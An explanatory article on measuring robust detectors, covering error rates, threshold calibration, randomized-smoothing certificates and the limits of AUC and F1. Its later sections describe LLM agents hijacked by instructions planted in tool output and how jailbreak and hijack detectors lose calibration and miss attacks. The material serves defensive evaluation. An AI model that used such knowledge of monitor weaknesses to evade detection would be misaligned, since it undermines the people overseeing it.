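# Measuring robust detectors: decision thresholds, error rates and certified radius

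## Scores, thresholds, attacks and guarantees

A detector is a program that decides whether an input belongs to a target class, such as malicious software or unsafe pictures. Inputs in the class are positives, and all others are negatives. Detectors built with machine learning can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail when someone deliberately alters an input, often by an amount too small for a human to notice. A robust detector makes the same decision despite such alterations.

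Two sets of methods help evaluate a robust detector. One comes from the statistics of diagnostic tests and measures how often the detector is wrong. The other, certified robustness, was developed in machine learning in the late 2010s and proves how much a given input can be altered without changing the detector's decision.

### Scores and errors

Most detectors first compute a number, the detector score, and a higher score means that the input is more likely to be a positive. The operator chooses a decision threshold, and the detector raises an alarm when the score passes it. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a detector of this kind, which online platforms use to catch re-uploads of known harmful pictures. The system reduces each picture to a short code, called a perceptual hash, built so that similar pictures get similar codes. The score is the similarity between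 the new picture's code and a stored picture's code, and the system declares a match when the score reaches the threshold.

An alarm on a positive is a true positive (TP), and an alarm on a negative is a false positive (FP). When the detector stays silent, a missed positive is a false negative (FN) and a correctly ignored negative is a true negative (TN). Suppose that a detector examines 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are positives:

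| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real positives | 93 (TP) | 7 (FN) | 100 |
| Real negatives | 60 (FP) | 840 (TN) | 900 |
| Total | 153 | 847 | 1,000 |

Four ratios follow from these counts:

- True-positive rate: TPR = TP / (TP + FN) = 93/100 = 0.93. Another name for it is recall.
- False-positive rate: FPR = FP / (FP + TN) = 60/900 ≈ 0.067.
- Prevalence = (TP + FN) / all inputs = 100/1,000 = 0.10.
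- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 93/153 ≈ 0.61.

Lowering the threshold can add alarms but never remove them, so the TPR and FPR each rise or stay the same. Flach (2016), in *ROC Analysis*, describes the same trade-off in medical terms, where sensitivity is the TPR and specificity is one minus the FPR.

The denominator of TPR contains only positives and that of FPR only negatives, so neither rate depends on how common positives are. Precision does. Writing π for the prevalence,

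precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

If only 1% of inputs are positives, the same detector, with the same two rates, produces about 9 true alarms and 66 false ones per 1,000 inputs. Its precision falls from 61% to 12%.

### Altered inputs and the size of an alteration

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause a machine learning system to make errors. The attacker usually starts from an ordinary input x and makes a change δ (delta) that is too small to alter what the input really is. An altered picture still shows what it showed before, and an altered malicious program still does its damage. Deciding whether a change is small requires a way to measure the distance between inputs.

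A picture is a long list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. The change δ is then a list of the same length. Its l2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length,

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²),

and its l-infinity norm is the largest single change, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. For δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0) the l2 norm is 0.5 and the l-infinity norm is 0.4.

An l2 limit caps the overall size of a change, which the attacker can concentrate in one place or spread thinly. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note that an l2 change of 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, a hundred pixels by 25, or a thousand by 8. An l-infinity limit caps the change to each input value separately and lets the attacker alter all of them.

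Limits in the l2 and l-infinity norms are not interchangeable. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour pictures, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers per picture, and a common l-infinity limit for attacks on it is 8/255. An attacker who changes every number by the full limit makes an l2 change of (8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74. A guarantee up to an l2 distance of 0.5 does not cover this attack, even though each number changes by only about 3% of its range.

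*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023), a study of malware detection, explains that neither norm suits a computer file. The bytes of a program are symbols, so adding 0.07 to one of them makes no sense, and a norm can compare only sequences of equal length. Attackers also insert and delete bytes. Inserting one byte at the front of a file shifts everything behind it, so nearly the whole file would appear changed in a position-by-position comparison.

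Edit distance, the smallest number of single-element insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other, avoids this. It is 1 for the shifted file and 2 from "flaw" to "lawn" (delete the f, add an n). One benchmark for a large edit distance comes from Huang and colleagues, who ran a commercial set of rules for YARA, a widely used malware-scanning tool, over a sample of files. In 83% of the rule matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the match, so an attacker could probably evade most of the rules by editing fewer bytes than that.

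### The threat model

A threat model specifies which inputs an attacker may change, in what way and by how much. Carlini and colleagues say it should cover the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by much the same criteria in its taxonomy. Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is empty because nobody can tell which experiment would contradict it.

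The attacker's goal matters for a detector because different attackers usually want different errors. A malware writer wants a false negative. Hardly anyone gains from making a harmless program look malicious, and Carlini and colleagues note that a defender may reasonably ignore such attacks. In other settings, an attacker might want to flood the operator with false alarms, so the threat model must also include changes to negative inputs.

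Security researchers usually assume the worst case, in which the attacker knows the detector, its threshold and its defence, and lacks only secrets that the defender can easily replace, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input. Sun and colleagues make this assumption for their strongest attacker, but they limit what an attacker can change. The attacker may alter the uploaded picture by up to a fixed l2 distance, but may not alter the stored reference picture, the hash or the threshold.

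### Failed attacks and proofs

To test robustness empirically, the tester runs every known attack within the threat model and reports the attack success rate, which is the share of initially correct decisions that an attack changes. The result may not hold against a better attack developed later. Defensive distillation, a way of retraining a neural network, cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built three new attacks and succeeded on 100% of the pictures they tried. Huang and colleagues recall that, months before a major 2018 conference opened, researchers had defeated six of nine defences accepted for it, and that thirteen more defences were defeated soon afterwards.

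A certificate is a proof that no change to a particular input within a stated distance, called the certified radius, can alter the detector's decision. Carlini and Wagner describe attacks and proofs as bounding the safe distance from opposite sides. A proof gives a lower bound on the safe distance around an input. An attack that succeeds at distance 0.8 shows that the safe distance is less than 0.8, but a failed attack establishes neither bound.

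A certificate covers even attack methods that nobody has invented yet. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) notes that an attacker who knows which statistics an empirical detector of adversarial inputs computes can craft inputs to evade it, whereas a certificate holds however the attacker produced the input. Testing cannot replace a certificate because there are too many possible inputs to check. Huang and colleagues calculate that a radius of 128 byte edits around a 10-kilobyte file contains more than 10⁶⁰⁶ different files.

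*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) also points out that a single counterexample inside the certified radius refutes a certificate, but not a reported attack success rate of 10%, which already allows for failures. Such a rate can also hide how weak the weakest inputs are. To test this, Jung and Szyller picked 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, all close to the model's decision boundary, and gave them wrong labels before training. They then looked for small changes to the pictures that would bring back the right label. Against one well-known empirical defence, they succeeded on 91% of the planted pictures that the model had learned, compared with 37% for a standard attack on ordinary pictures. The planted pictures were chosen to be fragile, so the 91% is not an estimate of everyday risk, but it shows that an average success rate can be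 far below the rate on vulnerable inputs.

Most certification methods are conservative, so a certified radius of 0.3 does not imply that an attack at 0.31 would work. Certificates also cover only the inputs that have been certified and the changes included in the threat model. Those of Sun and colleagues, with l2 radii of about 0.3, do not extend to cropping or rotation, which can move a picture far in l2 distance while barely altering what a person sees. They therefore report attack results as well as certificates. Across eight hashes, their defence reduced the average success rate of attackers with full knowledge from 98.6% to 11.8%, a figure that includes attacks no certificate rules out.

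### Deciding by a vote

Randomized smoothing turns an existing detector of any design, called the base detector, into one whose verdicts can be certified. The operator makes many copies of the input, adds separate random noise to each, and runs the base detector on every copy. The noise is usually Gaussian, which means that each number in a copy is shifted by an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma). The vote share p is the probability that the base detector flags a noisy copy, and the fraction of copies flagged is an estimate of p.

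This vote share, p, becomes the new detector score. The smoothed detector raises an alarm when p passes the decision threshold. With a threshold of 1/2 it follows the majority, but other thresholds are possible. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) smooth a safety filter for combined text and pictures and let it report "unsafe" at vote shares far below one half. Instead of adding Gaussian noise, Huang and colleagues delete bytes at random from program files.

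Voting helps because an attacker can move only the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. If the move is short compared with the spread of the noise, the old and new clouds largely overlap, and the vote share cannot change much, whatever the base detector. The smoothing theorem converts this overlap into an exact radius. The noise is far larger than the attacks it guards against. With σ = 0.25 on a CIFAR-10 picture, a typical noise pattern has an l2 length of about 0.25 × √3,072 ≈ 14, while smoothing at that noise level can rule out only changes shorter than about 1.

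### Example detector A

Detector A is a smoothed detector invented so that a reader can calculate every figure by hand with only a table of the normal distribution. Its inputs are lists of numbers, its noise is Gaussian with σ = 0.25, and its radii are l2 distances.

Vote shares crowd together near 0 and 1, so it is convenient to stretch them. The transformed score is

z = Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function: Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z. A vote share of 0.5 gives z = 0, a share of 0.841 gives z = 1, and a share of 0.977 gives z = 2. Since z rises whenever p rises, the two scores rank inputs identically, and any threshold on p has an exact equivalent on z. The smoothing theorem, moreover, takes its simplest form in z.

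For detector A, z follows a normal distribution with variance 1 in each class. The mean is −1.5 on negatives and +1.5 on positives. The middle positive therefore has a vote share of Φ(1.5) ≈ 0.933 and the middle negative one of about 0.067. Under majority voting the threshold is z = 0, which gives

TPR = Φ(1.5) ≈ 0.933 and FPR = 1 − Φ(1.5) ≈ 0.067.

The table above applies these rates to 1,000 inputs at a prevalence of 10%, rounded to whole inputs. Real vote shares may not follow such regular curves. Detector A also starts from exact vote shares, while a real operator has to estimate p from a limited number of copies.

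### Why error rates and a radius are both necessary

Detector A's rates on ordinary inputs, 0.933 and 0.067, don't measure how much tampering its decisions would withstand. A detector with the same distribution of z but twice the noise would have the same error rates, and by the smoothing theorem each certified radius would be twice as large.

A radius without error rates is just as incomplete. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that a certificate guarantees the decision won't change within the radius, not that it is correct. They imagine a classifier that ignores its input. The equivalent here is a base detector that flags every noisy copy with probability 0.75, whatever the copy contains. The vote share is then 0.75 for every input, so the majority vote always raises a certified alarm, and TPR and FPR are both 1. An input that an attacker has already altered can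 also receive a certificate, so a malicious file moved far enough into the benign region would be certified as benign.

Real classifiers show a milder form of the same conflict, because heavier noise allows larger certified radii but makes pictures harder for the base classifier to label. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues used noise with σ = 0.25 to classify 67% of unaltered test pictures correctly, and 49% provably correctly up to an l2 radius of 0.5. With σ = 1.00, they could guarantee correct classification out to a radius of 3.0 for 12% of the pictures, but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 44%.

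## Setting the decision threshold and measuring its error rates

Somebody has to deal with every alarm, so a sensible threshold starts from the number of false alarms that the operator can afford. The operator then takes four steps:

1. Turn the tolerable number of false alarms into a target FPR.
2. Score a set of known negatives, the calibration set, and place the threshold so that only the target share of them score above it.
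3. Freeze the threshold and count the alarms on separate positives and negatives.
4. Report the measured TPR and FPR with confidence intervals.

### From an alarm budget to a target FPR

The target FPR is the tolerable number of false alarms in a period divided by the number of negatives the detector will examine in that period. If detector A examines 100,000 inputs a day, 100 of them attacks, and its operator can check about 1,000 false alarms a day, the target is 1,000/99,900, or about 1%.

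Detector A's scores on negatives are normally distributed with mean −1.5 and variance 1, so 1% of them lie more than 2.326 above the mean. The threshold is therefore z = −1.5 + 2.326 = 0.826, which corresponds to a vote share of 0.80. Positives have a mean of +1.5, so TPR = Φ(1.5 − 0.826) = Φ(0.674) ≈ 75%. Each day the detector raises 75 true alarms and 999 false ones, so its precision is 75/1,074, or 7%.

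A target of 0.1% moves the threshold to z = 1.590, a vote share of 0.94. False alarms fall to about 100 a day and precision rises to 32%, but TPR drops to 46%, so the detector misses more than half the attacks.

FPR is measured per decision, so a detector that makes many decisions can raise many false alarms even at a low FPR. In *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) studied a monitor that looks for tampering in the data stream of a surgical research robot. It scores the stream in windows of 227 milliseconds, so it makes 15,850 decisions per hour of surgery. An FPR of 1% would mean about 158 false alarms an hour, and a limit of one false alarm an hour requires an FPR of about 0.006%. The monitor could detect a sudden false shift of 0.14 mm at the instrument's tip when judged by AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.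 But Zhang and colleagues found no usable threshold under any limit on false alarms that their held-out data could estimate.

### Placing the threshold with limited data

An operator has only a sample of negative scores, not their full distribution. With 10,000 calibration scores and a target FPR of 0.1%, the obvious choice of threshold is the tenth-highest score. This meets the target on average, but any particular calibration set may miss it. *FARE* (2026), a study in image forensics, gives the exact distribution of the true FPR, which is Beta(r, m + 1 − r) when the threshold is the r-th highest of m independent scores. For r = 10 and m = 10,000, the true FPR lies between about 0.05% and 0.17% for 95% of calibration sets.

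The weakest useful guarantee limits the FPR on average over calibration sets. *VAE-Inf* (2026) sorts n calibration scores in ascending order and sets the threshold to the score at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the target FPR. A new negative then exceeds the threshold with probability at most α. If the rank is n + 1, there is no corresponding score, so the threshold becomes infinite and the detector never raises an alarm. For a 1% target, this happens with fewer than 99 calibration negatives.

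Most operators want more than an average, because they will live with one calibration set. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, chooses the threshold so that the true FPR stays at or below α with 95% confidence. The simplest case uses the highest of n calibration scores as the threshold. The true FPR can exceed α only if none of the n scores fell in the top α of the distribution, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

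n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α) ≈ 3/α.

Showing with 95% confidence that the false positive rate (FPR) is at most 1% requires at least 299 negatives, and a 0.1% target requires at least 2,995. With Deng's 150 calibration images, even setting the threshold at the highest score gives only 78% confidence that the FPR is at most 1%.

An operator who gets this confidence from the minimum amount of data misses more attacks. For detector A and a 0.1% target, an operator with 3,000 negatives must set the threshold at the highest score among them, typically near z = 2.0, where TPR is 31%. With 10,000 negatives, the operator can use the fifth-highest score, typically near z = 1.8, where TPR is about 38%. An operator who knew the curve could reach 46%, and only a very large calibration set comes close to that.

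These calculations assume that the negatives are independent. A thousand pictures from one production batch, or a thousand windows from one operation, may carry little more information than a few independent ones. Deng recommends calibrating on the independent unit, such as the batch.

### Measuring the rates on separate data

The calibration set can't also serve as the test set, because the operator chose the threshold to perform well on it. *CrisisFake* (2026), which evaluates detectors of AI-generated text, derives every threshold from a calibration corpus, freezes it and applies it unchanged to the test data. An operator who tries several thresholds on the same data must also account for chance, because the best result is probably partly luck. *ShiftGuard* (2026) fixes its list of candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels and computes error bounds that hold for all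 of them at once with 95% probability.

For a measured rate p̂ based on n inputs, the Wilson interval is a good default:

If a detector's measured error rate on n independent examples is p̂, the Wilson score interval for its true error rate is ( p̂ + c²/2n ± c √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + c²/4n² ) ) / (1 + c²/n), with c = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

Suppose a test of detector A flags 375 of 500 attacks and 100 of 10,000 negatives. The interval for TPR runs from 71% to 79%, and that for FPR from 0.82% to 1.21%. The operator should expect between 820 and 1,210 false alarms a day. Precision is about 5.5% at the worst ends of both intervals and 8.7% at the best ends.

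A detector that raises no false alarms in a test can still have an FPR above zero. By the same calculation as for the calibration set, if there are no false alarms on n negatives, the 95% upper bound on the FPR is about 3/n. Showing with 95% confidence that the FPR is at most 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 fresh negatives if none causes a false alarm, or about 4,700 if one does.

Deng's experiments show how much a threshold chosen from a small calibration set can vary. With a 10% target and 150 calibration images, the measured FPR on separate images of magnetic tiles was usually between 5% and 9%, but one split of the data gave 97 false alarms in 786, or 12.3%, with an interval from 10.2% to 14.8%. A 95% guarantee allows occasional misses like this. On another inspection task, one detector's AUC varied by only about 0.006 over three splits, but its TPR ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%, so reporting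 the TPR from a single split would have been misleading.

### Thresholds chosen by cost, by F1 or by default

If the operator can put a price on each error, the expected cost per input is

π × (1 − TPR) × C_miss + (1 − π) × FPR × C_false,

where π is the prevalence. The cost is lowest at the score where positives are (1 − π)C_false / (πC_miss) times as likely as negatives. For detector A this likelihood ratio is e³ᶻ, so the best threshold is

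z = ⅓ ln[ (1 − π)C_false / (πC_miss) ].

If 100 in 100,000 inputs are attacks and a missed attack is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the optimal threshold is z = 0.767, close to the threshold for a 1% FPR. The same formula can be used to calculate how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm for a given threshold to be optimal. The 1% FPR threshold is optimal if a miss is about 84 times as bad, and majority voting is optimal only if a miss is 999 times as bad.

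Choosing the threshold that maximises F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, fixes the balance between false alarms and missed detections without considering how harmful each one is. The chosen threshold also depends on the prevalence of positives in the test data. F1 is highest near z = −0.04 on a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, but near z = 1.85 at the real prevalence of 0.1%. If detector A were tuned on balanced data, it would raise more than 7,000 false alarms a day.

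| Rule | Threshold z | Vote share | TPR | FPR | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1, balanced data | −0.04 | 0.48 | 94% | 7.3% | 94 | 7,260 | 1.3% |
| Majority vote | 0 | 0.50 | 93% | 6.7% | 93 | 6,670 | 1.4% |
| Cost, miss = 100 false alarms | 0.767 | 0.78 | 77% | 1.2% | 77 | 1,170 | 6% |
| Target FPR 1% | 0.826 | 0.80 | 75% | 1.0% | 75 | 999 | 7% |
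| Target FPR 0.1% | 1.590 | 0.94 | 46% | 0.1% | 46 | 100 | 32% |
| Highest F1, real prevalence | 1.85 | 0.97 | 36% | 0.04% | 36 | 40 | 47% |

Another common rule picks the threshold that maximizes the Youden statistic, TPR − FPR. For detector A, this threshold is the same as the majority vote. The rule gives the two rates equal weight, which rarely suits a setting with a thousand negatives for every attack.

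Certified detectors often stay at a vote share of 0.5 because nobody moved the threshold. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) compared 30 Windows malware detectors in *EXE-Bench*. They set the ordinary detectors to an FPR of 1% but left the certifiable ones at majority vote, reasoning that changing their output might interfere with certification. The two groups therefore ran at different false-alarm rates, which accounts for part of any difference in their F1 scores. This precaution is unnecessary for randomized smoothing. Huang and colleagues built adjustable thresholds into their byte-deletion method and proved that the certificates remain valid, although moving the threshold changes the radii.

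### Calibrating a smoothed detector

A smoothed detector has both a decision threshold on the vote share and the base detector's threshold for flagging a single noisy copy. Calibrating the base detector to a 1% FPR does not give the smoothed detector a 1% FPR.

The smoothed detector's FPR depends on how the flagged copies are spread over the negatives. If the base detector flags 30% of all noisy copies of negatives, the FPR under majority voting is 0 when every negative has a vote share of 0.3, but 30% when 30% of the negatives have a vote share of 1 and the rest have 0. For detector A, the base detector flags 14% of noisy copies of negatives, while the smoothed detector's FPR is 6.7% at majority vote and 1% at a vote share of 0.80. The operator therefore has to run the complete smoothed detector on the calibration set, with the same noise and number of copies as in use, and take the quantile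 of the resulting vote shares.

Estimated vote shares also produce ties, because with 100 copies the share can take only 101 values, and many negatives will have exactly the same one. Deng's guarantee still holds when there are ties if the detector raises an alarm only when the score is strictly above the threshold. Some FPRs then become unattainable, and the operator has to use the next lower attainable one.

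With a limited number of copies, the vote share may also be too close to the threshold for a confident verdict. Huang and colleagues use one batch of copies to choose a provisional verdict and another to compute a lower confidence bound on the support for it. If the bound falls below the threshold for that verdict, the detector abstains. An abstention has no certified radius, and *Robust Privacy* (2026) points out that hiding abstentions would overstate the guarantee.

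Abstentions should stay in the denominators of TPR and FPR, and each should count as flagged or not flagged depending on what the operator does with the input. Suppose a detector flags 70 of 100 attacks and abstains on 10, while for 1,000 negatives it flags 10 and abstains on 50. If the operator lets undecided inputs through, TPR is 70% and FPR is 1%. If the operator sends them for review, TPR is 80% and FPR is 6%. Dropping the abstentions gives a TPR of 78% and an FPR of 1.05%, which matches neither policy.

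*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares two kinds of noise for a smoothed intrusion detector. On one data set, the detector abstained on 68% of inputs with ordinary noise and on 8% with noise shaped to the permitted attacks. The share of inputs it classified correctly with a certificate was 72 percentage points lower with ordinary noise, and the 60-point gap in abstentions accounts for most of that difference. The final scores alone don't show that ordinary noise mostly made the detector undecided rather than wrong.

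### Rare attacks: detectors of hijacked LLM agents

An LLM agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a mail client or a payment service. An attacker can make the agent send data or money by planting instructions in the text that a tool returns. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests detectors that read the record of a finished session and flag it for an analyst. The paper first audits eleven earlier evaluations. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share.

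Their main data came from AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic sessions in five domains. The test pool held 831 hijacked sessions and 825 negatives, of which 600 were ordinary and 225 were hard negatives, meaning harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. They trained several detectors and set each threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's request, and kept its own decision rule. They then applied the precision formula to the measured TPR and FPR, assuming that only 2% of sessions were hijacked.

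| Detector | AUC | TPR | FPR | Precision at 2% | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tools and behaviour | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.076 | 203 |
| Neural network reading the sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.238 | 58 |
| Word-frequency model reading the full text | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0 (at most 0.004) | at least 0.771 | 15 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.073 | 233 |
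| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.313 | 0.054 | 324 |

Despite an AUC of 0.879, the logistic regression would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At a prevalence of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.4%. This is partly because Abbasi and colleagues set the threshold to meet a recall target, which doesn't limit the FPR, and the resulting FPR was 19%. A lower FPR would have reduced recall somewhat but given an analyst a more manageable queue.

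The kind of negatives mattered as much as their number. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be 0.117 if all negatives were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard. The reported precision of 0.076 comes from a pool with 27% hard negatives, a share the benchmark's designers chose. A reported FPR should include a description of the negatives used to measure it, preferably with a separate figure for each kind.

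The sequence network caught 68.2% of test attacks, although its threshold was meant to catch 80%. A model often gives higher scores to the attacks it was trained on than to new ones, so a threshold set on training data is likely to catch fewer new attacks than intended. The calibration data should be separate from both the training data and the test data.

The word-frequency model raised no false alarms on 825 negatives, which is still consistent with a true FPR of 0.4%. Its success came largely from how the benchmark's generator wrote the sessions. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of benign training sessions and under 5% of hijacked ones. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of recorded agent runs, the same model did no better than chance at ranking hijacked sessions above benign ones.

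Abbasi and colleagues tested their own detectors, one reimplementation and one released monitor, so their figures don't apply to the detectors in the audited papers. But at 2% prevalence, any detector that catches 80% of attacks needs an FPR of about 1.6% or less for at least half of its alerts to be real attacks.

### When the data shift

Every guarantee for a threshold assumes that future negatives come from the same population as the calibration set. *VoteAlign* (2026) limits the chance that its detector of adversarial images exceeds a target FPR, but states that calibrating on source data guarantees this limit only for the source population.

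Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how jailbreak detectors perform when this assumption fails. Jailbreaks are prompts written to make a language model produce content it would normally refuse. The researchers set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and applied them to prompts from real users. The FPR of MTK, a detector that reads the language model's internal states, ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across four language models. On a second collection of real prompts, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% target.

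With a calibration set of just 200, chance would explain an FPR of at most about 9%. A calibration set of the same size made up of real users' prompts also gave a lower FPR than the curated set. For MTK, a more specific cause was that its reference data included other Dolly prompts, so Dolly prompts received unusually low scores and lowered the threshold.

Recalibrating on real prompts brought MTK's FPR back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but the detector caught fewer attacks. On Llama-2, its average TPR over twelve kinds of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The 96.5% had depended on an FPR several times the stated one. TPR could also be very sensitive to the threshold. For one kind of attack, it rose from 11% to 100% as the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

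Time has a similar effect. Ponte and colleagues trained malware detectors on files from 2017 or earlier, then tested them on files dated 2019 to 2022 without changing the thresholds. The best detector's F1 fell from 0.99 to an average of 0.78. Not all of the fall is due to ageing, because the later files came from a different collection with a different mix of malware and harmless programs, and F1 depends on that mix.

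In the hijacked-agent study, new tools alone were enough to make a threshold unreliable. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all tool names at test time, the logistic regression's FPR rose from 19% to 66% and the sequence network's from 4.5% to 74%. The network's training data contained no unknown tools, so its response to them was arbitrary. Randomly hiding some tool names during training kept its FPR between 5% and 7%. This fixes only one cause of miscalibration, however, since a detector without this weakness also lost its calibration in a new domain.

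An operator can watch for drift without labels by comparing recent scores with those from calibration. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports that such a monitor detected 694 of 800 simulated shifts, with false-alarm rates of 2% to 10% depending on the classifier. Correcting the threshold after a shift is harder. Abbasi and colleagues used 200 unlabelled sessions from the new domain to reset theirs to the old overall alert rate. At 2% prevalence, the sequence network then caught only 12% to 27% of attacks. Matching the alert rate controls the analyst's workload, but changing the threshold cannot correct the detector's poor ranking of the new sessions.

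## What AUC and F1 say, and what they hide

Researchers comparing detectors usually report one or two summary figures instead of a full list of thresholds and error rates. The most common are AUC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds, and F1, which combines precision and recall at a single threshold. Both can be high for a detector that is of little use in practice.

### From ten scores to an ROC curve

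The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which radar engineers devised during the Second World War, plots TPR against FPR as the threshold falls. Suppose a detector scores four positives and six negatives. With the threshold above every score, the detector flags nothing and both rates are 0. Lowering the threshold past one input at a time gives these figures:

| Score of the newly flagged input | Class | TPR | FPR | Precision |
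|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | positive | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.91 | positive | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.84 | negative | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 0.78 | positive | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 0.62 | negative | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.55 | negative | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | positive | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 0.31 | negative | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.12 | negative | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

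Each positive moves the curve up by 1/4, and each negative moves it right by 1/6. AUC is the area under the curve. Every step to the right adds a column 1/6 wide and as tall as the current TPR, so

AUC = (0.50 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 6 = 5/6 ≈ 0.833.

The height of each column is the share of positives that score above that negative. The average height is therefore the share of all positive-negative pairs in which the positive scores higher. Counting the pairs gives the same answer. The four positives outscore 6, 6, 5 and 3 negatives, for a total of 20 of the 24 pairs. If a positive and a negative tie, the curve moves diagonally and the pair counts as half. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

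For detector A, take a random positive and a random negative. Their z values are independent normal variables with means 1.5 and −1.5 and variance 1, so the difference between them is normal with mean 3 and variance 2. The positive scores higher whenever this difference is above zero, so

AUC = Φ(3/√2) = Φ(2.121) ≈ 0.983.

The vote shares have the same AUC as the z values, because only the order of the inputs matters.

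### Low false-positive rates count for little

Detector A misses a quarter of attacks at an FPR of 1% and more than half at 0.1%, despite its high AUC of 0.983. AUC is the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 1, and 99% of that range lies above an FPR of 1%, which is too high for detector A's operator to accept. If detector A's TPR were 40 percentage points lower on average at FPRs below 1%, and the same everywhere else, its AUC would fall by only 0.004.

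Two detectors can therefore have the same AUC but differ greatly in how useful they are to an operator. For example, detector X has the same scores as detector A on negatives, but its z values on positives have a mean of 0.872 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its AUC is Φ(2.372/√1.25) = 0.983, the same as detector A's.

| FPR | TPR of detector A | TPR of detector X |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 46% | 8% |
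| 1% | 75% | 54% |
| 4.1% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 96% | 99% |

The two ROC curves cross at an FPR of about 4.1%. Detector X catches more attacks above that point and detector A catches more below it. An operator with a 1% FPR limit would catch 75 of 100 attacks with detector A and 54 with detector X.

Berrada, Cheney and colleagues (2019), in *A baseline for unsupervised advanced persistent threat detection in system-level provenance*, give a more extreme example. They searched for intruders among the processes running on a computer. In their largest data set, only 46 of about 282,000 processes belonged to the attack. If a detector ranked all the attack processes between 900th and 1,000th out of 200,000, its AUC would be above 0.995. Berrada and colleagues call this result nearly useless because an analyst would have to check about 900 harmless processes before reaching the first attack.

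That judgement depends on how many processes the analyst can check. An analyst who can check 100 finds no attacks, while one who can check 1,000 finds them all at an FPR below 0.5%, even though the AUC is the same for both.

AUC can also understate how useful a ranking is. In a second hypothetical ranking, half of the attacks are in the top ten and the other half are near rank 100,000. The AUC is only about 0.75, although the analyst would find an attack almost at once. Berrada and colleagues prefer normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a measure that comes from search engine evaluation. An attack at rank i adds 1/log₂(i + 1) to a ranking's total, and nDCG is that total divided by the total for a perfect ranking. With ten attacks, the nDCG is about 0.22 for the first ranking and about 0.72 for the second, if five attacks fill the first five places. The second ranking therefore scores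 higher on nDCG, even though it scores lower on AUC.

### Partial AUC and TPR at a fixed FPR

Partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen FPR limit. Dividing it by the limit gives the average TPR over that range. With a limit of 1%, this average is 0.63 for detector A and 0.32 for detector X.

In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (2024), Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues simulated a similar pair of classifiers with crossing ROC curves. The full AUC did not distinguish them, but the partial AUC up to an FPR of 10% did. The partial AUC also stayed the same whether positives made up 1%, 10% or 50% of the data.

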